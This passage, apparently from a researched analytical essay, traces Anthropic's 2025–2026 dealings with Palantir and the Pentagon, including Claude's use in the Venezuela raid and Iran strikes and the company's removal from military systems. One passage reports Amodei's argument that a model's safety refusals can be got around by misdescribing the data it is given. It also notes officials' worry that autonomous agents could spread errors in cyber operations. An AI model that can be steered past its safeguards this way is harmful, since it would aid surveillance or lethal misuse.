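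Even so, the change was substantial. Intelligence analysis uses material an agency already has, while collection acquires more, and offensive cyber operations break into or damage someone else's systems. Collection and cyber operations are things an agency does to other people, which makes it harder to present Claude as an assistant that reads documents.

The permission for cyber operations is the most significant item in the table for anyone worried about losing control of AI. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that Claude could autonomously complete complex software projects for both offensive and defensive operations. The complaint also warned that models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with little human input, present greater risks than chatbots. Anthropic was thus allowing a customer to use Claude for hacking, where a mistake by an autonomous model could spread to systems that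 nobody had meant to attack. The Pentagon's tests might catch some unreliable behavior in advance, but Anthropic could not watch for problems once the work began.

The court did not establish when each permission took effect. A public hint came in June 2025, when Anthropic announced Claude Gov and offered the models for "strategic planning and operational support" as well as intelligence analysis. In October Axios reported the plan to allow cyber operations. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was openly listing operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. A reader could have seen the general direction, but Anthropic published no list of exceptions that would have made each change clear.

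Anthropic says it worked with the Pentagon on the changes, in recognition of the department's "unique missions". Anthropic had entered early to influence how the military used AI. On the public record of 2025, the Pentagon seems to have influenced Anthropic's rules at least as much as Anthropic influenced the Pentagon's use of AI. A defender could argue that the first policy was written for the general public and fitted soldiers badly, so it was sensible to revise it after a year's experience. That argument is convincing for a rule against analyzing foreign communications, but less so for the ban on malicious cyber operations, which Anthropic had promised to keep.

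In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to negotiate over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage policy there and accept "all lawful uses", then extended the demand to every current and future use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining limits but kept the two restrictions. By the end of the year it was therefore willing to accept more uses than its contracts had allowed in January. If the Pentagon had taken the offer, the public bans of 2024 on uses such as disinformation might have disappeared from Anthropic's contracts, leaving only the law to prevent those uses.

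### Amodei's message to staff about Gulf money

The best evidence of how Amodei explained compromises to his employees in 2025 is a Slack message, obtained by WIRED, about investors rather than the Pentagon. He sent it in July, the month of the $200 million agreement, to tell staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, described the plan as an ethical reversal because Anthropic had opposed taking money from authoritarian governments.

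In passages quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He called the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

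The plan is in tension with his main reason for supplying the Pentagon, which was to keep democracies ahead of autocracies. The two are compatible if the investors receive only a financial return, because the Gulf states would then be funding an American company's lead without gaining its models or a say in how it used them. But a company that expects to need more money from a government may hesitate to offend it. The Pentagon also had reason to care about the plan, since the vetting for a facility clearance normally covers foreign ownership and influence.

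Amodei evidently thought that his employees deserved an explanation and that many would dislike the decision. In the message, he appealed to the company's founding belief that careful people must build the most advanced models if anyone does. An employee who accepts that belief can regard almost any unpleasant customer or investor as necessary for staying at the frontier. The argument has no obvious limit, which may be why Anthropic's defenders put so much weight on specific limits such as the two restrictions.

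The employees' replies to Amodei have not become public. Someone with access to his message gave it to a journalist, perhaps in protest. No similar message about Claude Gov or the July agreement has emerged. No Anthropic employee is known to have publicly opposed either at the time, though the people who know most about a model for classified networks may not be free to debate it.

### The argument over cutting ties with Palantir

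After Trump returned to office, the Palantir partnership took on new significance in the wider AI safety community. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is American democracy at risk?* suggested pressing Karnofsky and Amodei to stop talking about "entente" and to cut Anthropic's ties with Palantir and similar companies. The suggestion was for people who feared that an illiberal government might be in power when someone built artificial general intelligence.

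Another participant doubted that this would achieve much. They argued that leaving Palantir would hardly change when such AI arrived and probably would not decide whether the United States became a "soft dictatorship". They also thought the pressure would fail, because it required Anthropic's leaders to act against their clear interests and because Amodei probably did not consider himself accountable to effective altruists at all. They added that a Chinese victory in the race could be very bad. They thought the United States might recover fairly quickly from its present troubles, and they expected it to remain somewhat less dictatorial than China even in the worst case, though they granted that it had been much more willing to interfere in other countries.

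The reply was that such a recovery depends on institutions that change slowly, and that people in power might overcome those institutions if AI made dictatorship possible. On this view, how closely AI companies had tied themselves to the security services would matter enormously if the technology arrived under the current administration. Asked to explain, a participant said close ties would intensify the arms race, leaving less time to make AI safe, and make it more likely that whoever controlled the first such system would use it to rule.

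These critics thought that misuse by the government could itself be catastrophic, whereas in November 2024 Hubinger had treated it as a lesser problem than catastrophe.

The skeptic was probably right to doubt that a pressure campaign would work. Effective altruists had helped to staff Anthropic, but by 2025 the company could raise money from far larger investors, and a forum had no formal power over it. The claim that leaving would change little is less certain. Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a senior official admitted to Axios in February 2026 that competitors were "just behind" for specialized government work. Withdrawing in 2025 might therefore have delayed the military somewhat. It would also have removed the one supplier then insisting on the two restrictions, which participants who feared a dictatorship also had reason to worry about.

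## The Venezuela raid and disquiet among Anthropic's staff, January to March 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed sites in Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores. The raid gave people arguing about the Palantir deal a real case to discuss, after they had relied on hypothetical ones in 2024 and 2025. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that more than 150 aircraft took part. Venezuela's defense ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

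### What Claude did in the raid

The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-February that the military had used Claude in the operation. In a Journal report republished by To Vima, people familiar with the matter said this happened through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

Claude's exact role is unknown. Two people told Axios that the military had used it both to prepare for the raid and during it. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that an image had circulated of Claude running alongside the Maven Smart System during the operation (*Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).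 Maven combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, so Claude may have been helping officials search or summarize that intelligence.

Albergotti argues that Claude "played no meaningful role" because the technology was not yet good enough. His sources at Palantir would know how the company uses such models, but Palantir also had a commercial reason to play down the quarrel. The Journal later reported that the military had also used Claude for mission planning and war games, and a model that helps to plan a raid could affect the outcome even if nobody used it during the raid.

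The military's use of Claude in the raid probably complied with Anthropic's terms, since both sides of a bitter dispute thought it did. In a March memo, the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that the existing contract with "our Prime contractor", presumably Palantir, "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned. People close to Anthropic were also confident that the military had complied. Several news outlets pointed out that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using Claude for violence. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses, and that any direct part by Claude in the gunfire would probably have violated its terms with the Pentagon. Fortune's account is doubtful, because the Pentagon had its own, looser version of the policy, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned no general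 ban on lethal operations in it.

An employee who had read Anthropic's public summary in June 2024 would have expected Claude to help analysts warn diplomats about possible military action. The raid nineteen months later showed that Anthropic's terms also allowed the military to use Claude during an attack that killed dozens of people.

### What Anthropic asked Palantir

Soon after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in it, according to a senior administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The official thought the question implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot".

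*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported the account Michael gave on a podcast in March. He said that when he heard about the question, he imagined Claude failing, or refusing a request, in the middle of the next such raid. He went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on a single supplier with no alternative ready.

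Palantir has said very little. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune that he had been in numerous discussions with all the parties but did not want to "out conversations". The closest thing to Palantir's version is Albergotti's report that the raid came up in one of the companies' regular check-ins, and that a senior Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that the executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon, so this version is largely the Pentagon's account of what Palantir had told it.

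Anthropic denied the story. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that the account was "false" and that the company had not expressed concerns to any partner. The Wall Street Journal's *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026) later reported that the company described the exchange as a routine call between partners.

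In its statements, Anthropic denies that it complained but does not rule out that the conversation took place. The two sides may therefore disagree only about what the question implied. The Pentagon's impression came secondhand from a Palantir executive who had inferred disapproval, and reporters then heard it from officials who were already angry with Anthropic. A New York Times explainer, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), cites a Journal report that Anthropic had "raised concerns" with Palantir, a claim Anthropic disputes.

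In a sworn declaration, Michael attributed the comment to an unnamed Anthropic executive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, the morality of the raid or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of its tools. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it punished Anthropic, that the company did not object to their use in that situation.

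Anthropic had ordinary reasons to ask Palantir about the raid. Rinehart argues that President Trump and General Caine had described it in enough detail to make anyone at the company wonder whether its technology was involved. Shanahan thought the circulating image had prompted the questions. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on classified networks, so asking Palantir was one of its few ways to check whether a customer was following its policy. The question is therefore weak evidence of dissent inside the company. The Pentagon's reaction is more informative, because a supplier can hardly enforce a contract if its customer treats a question about compliance as a threat.

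### The break with the Pentagon

The dispute over terms began before the raid, in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" and Anthropic offered to drop most of its limits but keep the two restrictions. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft terms by email. Amodei said Anthropic did not consider Claude safe for either restricted use, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei to give way by February 27, or the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

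Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, while talks continued, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. Hegseth made it formal on March 3, 53 days after the memo that had allowed 180. The designation barred Anthropic from national security systems as both a contractor and a subcontractor, so it could not keep supplying them through Palantir after a transition period. Yet on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

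### What reporters heard about the staff

The most detailed account of employees' concerns is about 2024. According to the Journal, some employees questioned the Palantir deal when Anthropic made it, asking whether there were ways to hold users accountable and whether the military might use Claude in operations that killed people. At a company-wide meeting late that year, Amodei told them the work was more mundane, comparing it to speeding up the government's paperwork and back-office tasks.

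The Journal did not identify the employees or say how many there were. Only two employees had taken part in the LessWrong discussion of November 2024, and neither had raised the possibility of deaths, but others at the company evidently had doubts that they did not publish. The Journal's account complicates Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright" with its staff. The comparison to paperwork fits much of what Anthropic and Palantir had announced, but they had also offered Claude for decisions in "time-sensitive situations". Amodei may have been describing the first uses honestly, but an employee who relied on his answer would still have had good reason to feel misled after Caracas.

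Axios reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had to deal with "internal disquiet among its engineers about working with the Pentagon", citing one unnamed source "familiar with that dynamic". Axios did not say how many engineers were uneasy, what they objected to, or whether they had told management. The wording suggests that the unease was about working with the Pentagon at all, which would make it broader than concern about the two restrictions.

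Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* mentions "Anthropic employees upset about the Venezuela revelations". The phrase comes from a description of what Pentagon officials believed about Amodei's motives, not from reporting on the staff. The officials thought he meant his February 26 statement to impress those employees, as well as engineers at rival companies. They were in a poor position to know what Anthropic's staff felt, and they had an interest in portraying Amodei's refusal as a performance. Palantir might have told them what it heard from Anthropic, but Axios did not say so.

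The evidence of staff support is no better. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that Amodei's stance had "won support from his employees", but cited no one. A later Post report, also in the Inquirer, said that Anthropic's employees "cheered its moves in online posts". This is somewhat stronger evidence because readers could look for the posts, but the Post didn't name the employees or say how many there were. Praising an employer in public is also much safer than criticizing it, particularly when the US president is attacking the company.

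None of these reports names an employee who opposed or defended the military work. In a sworn declaration quoted by AIChief, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied that she or any other employee had told the Pentagon during the negotiations that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Heck was giving evidence for the company in a lawsuit, so her declaration does not show what she or her colleagues thought of the partnership.

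At OpenAI, by contrast, the robotics engineer Caitlin Kalinowski resigned publicly on March 7 after the company made its own deal with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Anthropic had refused to cross roughly the same lines, so its employees who shared her objections had less reason to leave.

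### A letter signed elsewhere

A post by KellyMartinez_Mod (2024) in *Tech Worker Revolt*, a discussion thread on a legal website, states that more than 900 Anthropic employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" to protest against the company's Pentagon contract. If this were true, it would outweigh all of the evidence above, because the company had somewhat more than 2,000 employees and a large part of the workforce would have revolted.

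The claim that Anthropic employees signed the letter is false. The signatories worked at Google and OpenAI and were supporting Anthropic's position. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on February 27, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* (2026) also identifies the signatories as staff of those two companies. The thread that credits the letter to Anthropic employees is dated April 2024, almost two years before the events it describes.

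The mistake reverses the letter's meaning. The signatories wanted their own employers to keep the limits that Anthropic was defending. The letter is evidence of feeling at rival laboratories, and it doesn't show how many people at Anthropic objected to working with Palantir or the Pentagon.

### Amodei's leaked message

On February 27, within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, Amodei wrote a 1,600-word message to Anthropic's staff. The Information published it on March 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, the message went to more than 2,000 employees.

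Amodei spent much of the message attacking OpenAI, which had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" and was relying partly on a "safety layer" of technical protections. Amodei judged that such protections were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will review its output before a weapon fires, whether the data it is analyzing concerns Americans or foreigners, or how the user obtained that data. Someone could get around a refusal by misdescribing the data.

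This strong argument also applies to Claude, which helps explain why Amodei fought so hard over the contract's wording. He told the staff that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this suspicious because the phrase exactly matched the use that worried Anthropic most. Michael has disputed the company's description of the final offer.

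A contract is also a limited safeguard, since Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. The Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement provided for researchers with security clearances to monitor how the military used its models. A LessWrong commenter had asked Anthropic for something similar in November 2024. OpenAI's arrangement might prove weak in practice, but it included a way to see how the models were used, which the two restrictions did not.

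Amodei also wrote about Palantir, which had offered both AI companies a classifier, a program that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir had misunderstood Anthropic's objection and assumed that he had "some unhappy employees" and needed something to placate them or make "what is happening invisible to them". The Journal's sources, however, said that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had suggested ways for Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms while keeping safeguards, and that Anthropic had turned them down.

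The passage suggests that Palantir's executives, at least as Amodei understood them, treated unrest among Anthropic's staff as a normal business problem and thought the company might pay for a way to manage it. They could have learned about real unrest from their contacts at Anthropic, or assumed it because other technology companies had faced protests over military work. Amodei quoted the assumption to reject it. He wanted his employees to see that he objected to what the Pentagon might do with Claude, and that calming the staff would not address that objection.

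He also gave the staff a political explanation for the break, writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, and had held its red lines "with integrity". He thought the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". The employees he worried about most were OpenAI's, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch" and wanted to keep from believing their company's account. He probably would not have written this way if he had expected his own staff to revolt that week.

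Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reported that the message, once public, angered people who had broadly sympathized with Anthropic, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. On March 5 Amodei apologized for the tone. He wrote that the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views", that it came at the end of a difficult day, and that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to.

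Someone with access to the internal message had given it to a journalist, as had happened with his July 2025 message about Gulf investment. The motive is unclear. The leaker might have been an employee who disliked the company's leadership, or one who admired the message and wanted outsiders to read it.

### Whether unease became support

The evidence that employees were uneasy about the Pentagon comes from one unnamed source, and the evidence that they rallied behind Amodei when he stood up to it comes from uncounted online posts. Some employees may well have gone from unease to support, but the reports do not show that anyone changed their mind. The engineers who felt disquiet in February and the employees who cheered at the end of the month could have been different people.

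By late February, the dispute had also changed the difficult question for employees from whether Anthropic should supply the military to whether it should give in to a government that was threatening to punish it. Employees who had always disliked the Palantir deal and those who had always favored it could both oppose giving in, so support for Amodei's refusal is poor evidence of support for the partnership.

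Amodei still supported military work. In his February 26 statement, he listed Anthropic's deployments on classified networks and at the national laboratories as achievements. In March, Nolan reported, Amodei promised to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost for as long as necessary. The Journal reported that company officials had recently learned that Anthropic had been in line for a Pentagon contract to work on controlling drones with AI, but lost its chance because of the negotiations. Employees who admired the refusal may not have known about the possible contract.

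Amodei's stand also did nothing for the employees who, according to Pentagon officials, were angry about the Venezuela raid, because the public fight was over two other uses of Claude. Neither of the two restrictions covered the raid, which took place abroad, and no one has suggested that Claude chose and attacked targets without a human. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

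But once Amodei had refused, his staff may have made it harder for him to retreat. Reuters, as quoted by The Decoder, reported during the last attempts at a settlement that he could not appear to give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had been drawn to Anthropic by his stance. The report was mainly about investors, some of whom were frustrated with him, and it does not show that employees threatened to leave. Staff could plausibly have constrained him even so, because a company that recruits people by promising to put safety first will find it hard to abandon a promise it has just defended in front of the whole industry. If so, employees had some influence over the company without organizing.

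There is less evidence that Anthropic gained the influence over the Pentagon that Amodei had hoped for by entering early. Officials came to value Claude, which Shanahan called the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military". The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was supposed to give Anthropic bargaining power. But when Michael realized how great that dependence was, he concluded that no supplier should have such power and went looking for others. Ma reported that Michael told the podcast he wanted all the leading companies on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy".

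A defender of the strategy could point to OpenAI's contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. After criticism from the public and its own employees, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal probably helped make those terms a public issue. But Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said the contract still gave the Pentagon "all lawful use", and lawyers quoted in the press doubted that words such as "deliberate" would prevent the incidental collection of Americans' data. Any influence Anthropic had on OpenAI's terms came from refusing the Pentagon in public. Its 15 months of quiet cooperation on classified networks mattered mainly because they had made the refusal disruptive enough for officials to notice.

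## War in Iran and the removal of Claude from the Pentagon, March to December 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. American commanders were planning strikes with software that included Claude, and the Pentagon had no replacement ready, so the military relied on Claude during the war.

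### Claude's part in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software for the military, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted AI to sort it first. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users.

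Maven gives officers one map with the information they used to collect from eight or nine systems. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone footage. An officer selects a target, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

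Maven's users reach language models through Palantir AIP, where they can ask questions in ordinary English, have a model analyze documents, or build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, find patterns across thousands of detections, and develop possible courses of action. CSIS reports that Anthropic supplied the model behind these functions. Palantir had also built some of Maven's workflows with Anthropic's coding tools, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

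Journalists disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets. Capital Brief, relaying The Washington Post, described Claude as embedded in a system that identified and prioritized targets in real time. The Decoder went further, saying Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) called Claude an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. It pointed out that Maven's main functions are older than any large language model.

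Defense One's account fits the system's design better, though "add-on" may understate Claude's effect. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about ten times what they could have managed before Maven. Computer vision alone might account for that increase, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributed.

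By April 8 the military had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In late 2024 Amodei had compared the Palantir work to speeding up the government's paperwork. Some of Claude's work in Maven probably still fitted that description, but the work now included planning air strikes.

### The school in Minab

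On the morning of February 28, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports said at least 175 people were killed. Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, later identified 157 of them by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to an Associated Press article quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to tell reporters whether AI had played any part. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

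Most press accounts blame outdated information. The school building once belonged to a neighboring military base, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to a New York Times report summarized by Defense One, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and kept treating the building as military. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other.

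Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who looked only at outdated material would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive. Newsweek also cited ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as causes.

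Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be correct, but Palantir had an interest in saying so, and the people with the best evidence had not published it. Software can also work as intended and still present a ten-year-old record as current.

If the published accounts are right, the mistake entered the records long before Claude existed. Claude could still have contributed by helping the military move faster than people could check. Defense One argues that this is what went wrong, because Maven let planners go from possible targets to a final selection before anyone had verified each step. Palantir's Shyam Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says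 the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may have vetted the targets beforehand, but the planner would have almost no time to notice an error they had missed.

Sankar argued that AI does not pick the targets, and Pentagon policy requires a human to select each one, so Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike. Defense One concluded that Amodei's focus on whether AI is reliable enough for lethal force was too narrow because it did not address the military's preference for speed.

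The strike also casts doubt on the benefits that Anthropic and Palantir promised. In November 2024 they offered agencies a tool that would find patterns in large amounts of scattered data. Such a tool should find contradictions such as an analyst's old note that conflicts with an entry in a target database. Perhaps the note was in a system that Maven could not search, or perhaps nobody searched for it.

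### What the supplier knew

In June 2026 Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His uncertainty is believable because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks. For the same reason, he could describe the Pentagon's policy that a human decides but could not have confirmed that officers followed it that morning.

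Investigators of a civilian plane crash normally bring in the manufacturer, which can then correct a design fault. Anthropic is not known to have had a similar role here. If Claude had left a crucial line out of a summary of a file on the school, Anthropic would have needed to know about it to prevent similar errors. It could have asked Palantir, but its question about the Venezuela raid in January had alarmed the Pentagon, and by June Anthropic was suing the government. Given Amodei's ignorance, it remains possible that Claude contributed to the deaths of more than a hundred children and that Anthropic will never find out.

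Anthropic's employees were presumably in much the same position, apart from any with clearances and a reason to be told. Their reaction to Minab is poorly documented. CSIS and Defense One both mention the protest at Google, but neither discusses what Anthropic's employees thought of supplying the same program eight years later. An employee who wanted to object would also not have known what the company's technology did, as Google's protesters had.

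### A split between two courts

Anthropic's legal challenge had two parts because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal court in California heard the challenge to one designation, to Trump's order, and to Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing business with Anthropic. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge to the other designation.

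On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before acting against it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. The court thought this was hard to reconcile with the fact that officials had kept negotiating with the company after declaring it a danger.

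The D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data through it, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). She argued that the law's history concerned hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

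On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

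A final victory would clear Anthropic's name and make it easier for defense contractors to deal with the company, but it would not put Claude back into Maven. The California court stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. In June, Trump also weakened every supplier's position with a memo that, in Constantin's account, forbids companies to disable, degrade or modify a model the military depends on unless the government approves. The memo matters mainly for companies that can access their deployed models and might want to cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and Anthropic has no such access on classified networks.

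### Seven months to remove Claude

On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that timetable, Claude would have remained in use for the first 38 days of bombing. Some units moved sooner. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel told Janes, a defense publisher, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

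The Pentagon's Emil Michael said the delay occurred because the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI company and connecting another model to a classified system takes a lot of work. On September 10 he told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

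The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean article based on the BBC's report, says the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but fell behind because so many systems contained it. The article gives Maven as an example of a system that had used Claude. If Maven helped cause the delay, Michael put the change too early when he said "months ago". He had a reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources may have counted small remnants that he ignored.

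Sankar told CBS on October 11 that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations. Pentagon staff now chose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official at the same conference told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified platform, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

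Replacing Claude took seven months, near the low end of the setback that officers had predicted to Amodei, although Claude kept running for much of that time. The two men who called the change painless had both helped manage it. Still, during a war, the Pentagon found several companies willing to do the work without Anthropic's two restrictions. This makes it harder to believe that Anthropic could have kept the military from using language models for long by refusing to work with it in 2024, though fewer alternatives were ready then.

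### Palantir and Anthropic after the Pentagon

The partnership of November 2024 has lost its best-known customer, but the companies still do business. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked Sankar in late October whether he regretted working with Anthropic. "I don't regret it," Sankar replied, adding that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" and still worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* that Palantir had since put a lot of effort into letting customers switch models safely. Palantir can therefore keep Anthropic as a supplier without depending on it, and Anthropic has less bargaining power over Palantir's customers than before. It is unclear whether intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, still use Claude through Palantir.

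Sankar has little sympathy for the ideas that led many of Anthropic's first employees to join the company. On CBS he called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult" with a messianic complex and said that most American AI researchers shared its outlook. He told Thompson that people could believe what they liked, but that he objected when they presented such beliefs to the public as technical criticism. Employees who accepted the partnership as a way to bring careful people into government work were relying on Palantir, whose chief technology officer regards their main fear as a kind of religion.

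The companies have also argued about data. In June 2026 Anthropic gave itself the right to keep customers' usage records from its Fable model for 30 days, so that it could detect "complex and novel attacks". In September The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies feared AI developers might learn from their secrets. Before it would offer the models through its software, Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would retain no data, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). The claim about Palantir comes from one unnamed person. Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on customers' data unless the customer agrees.

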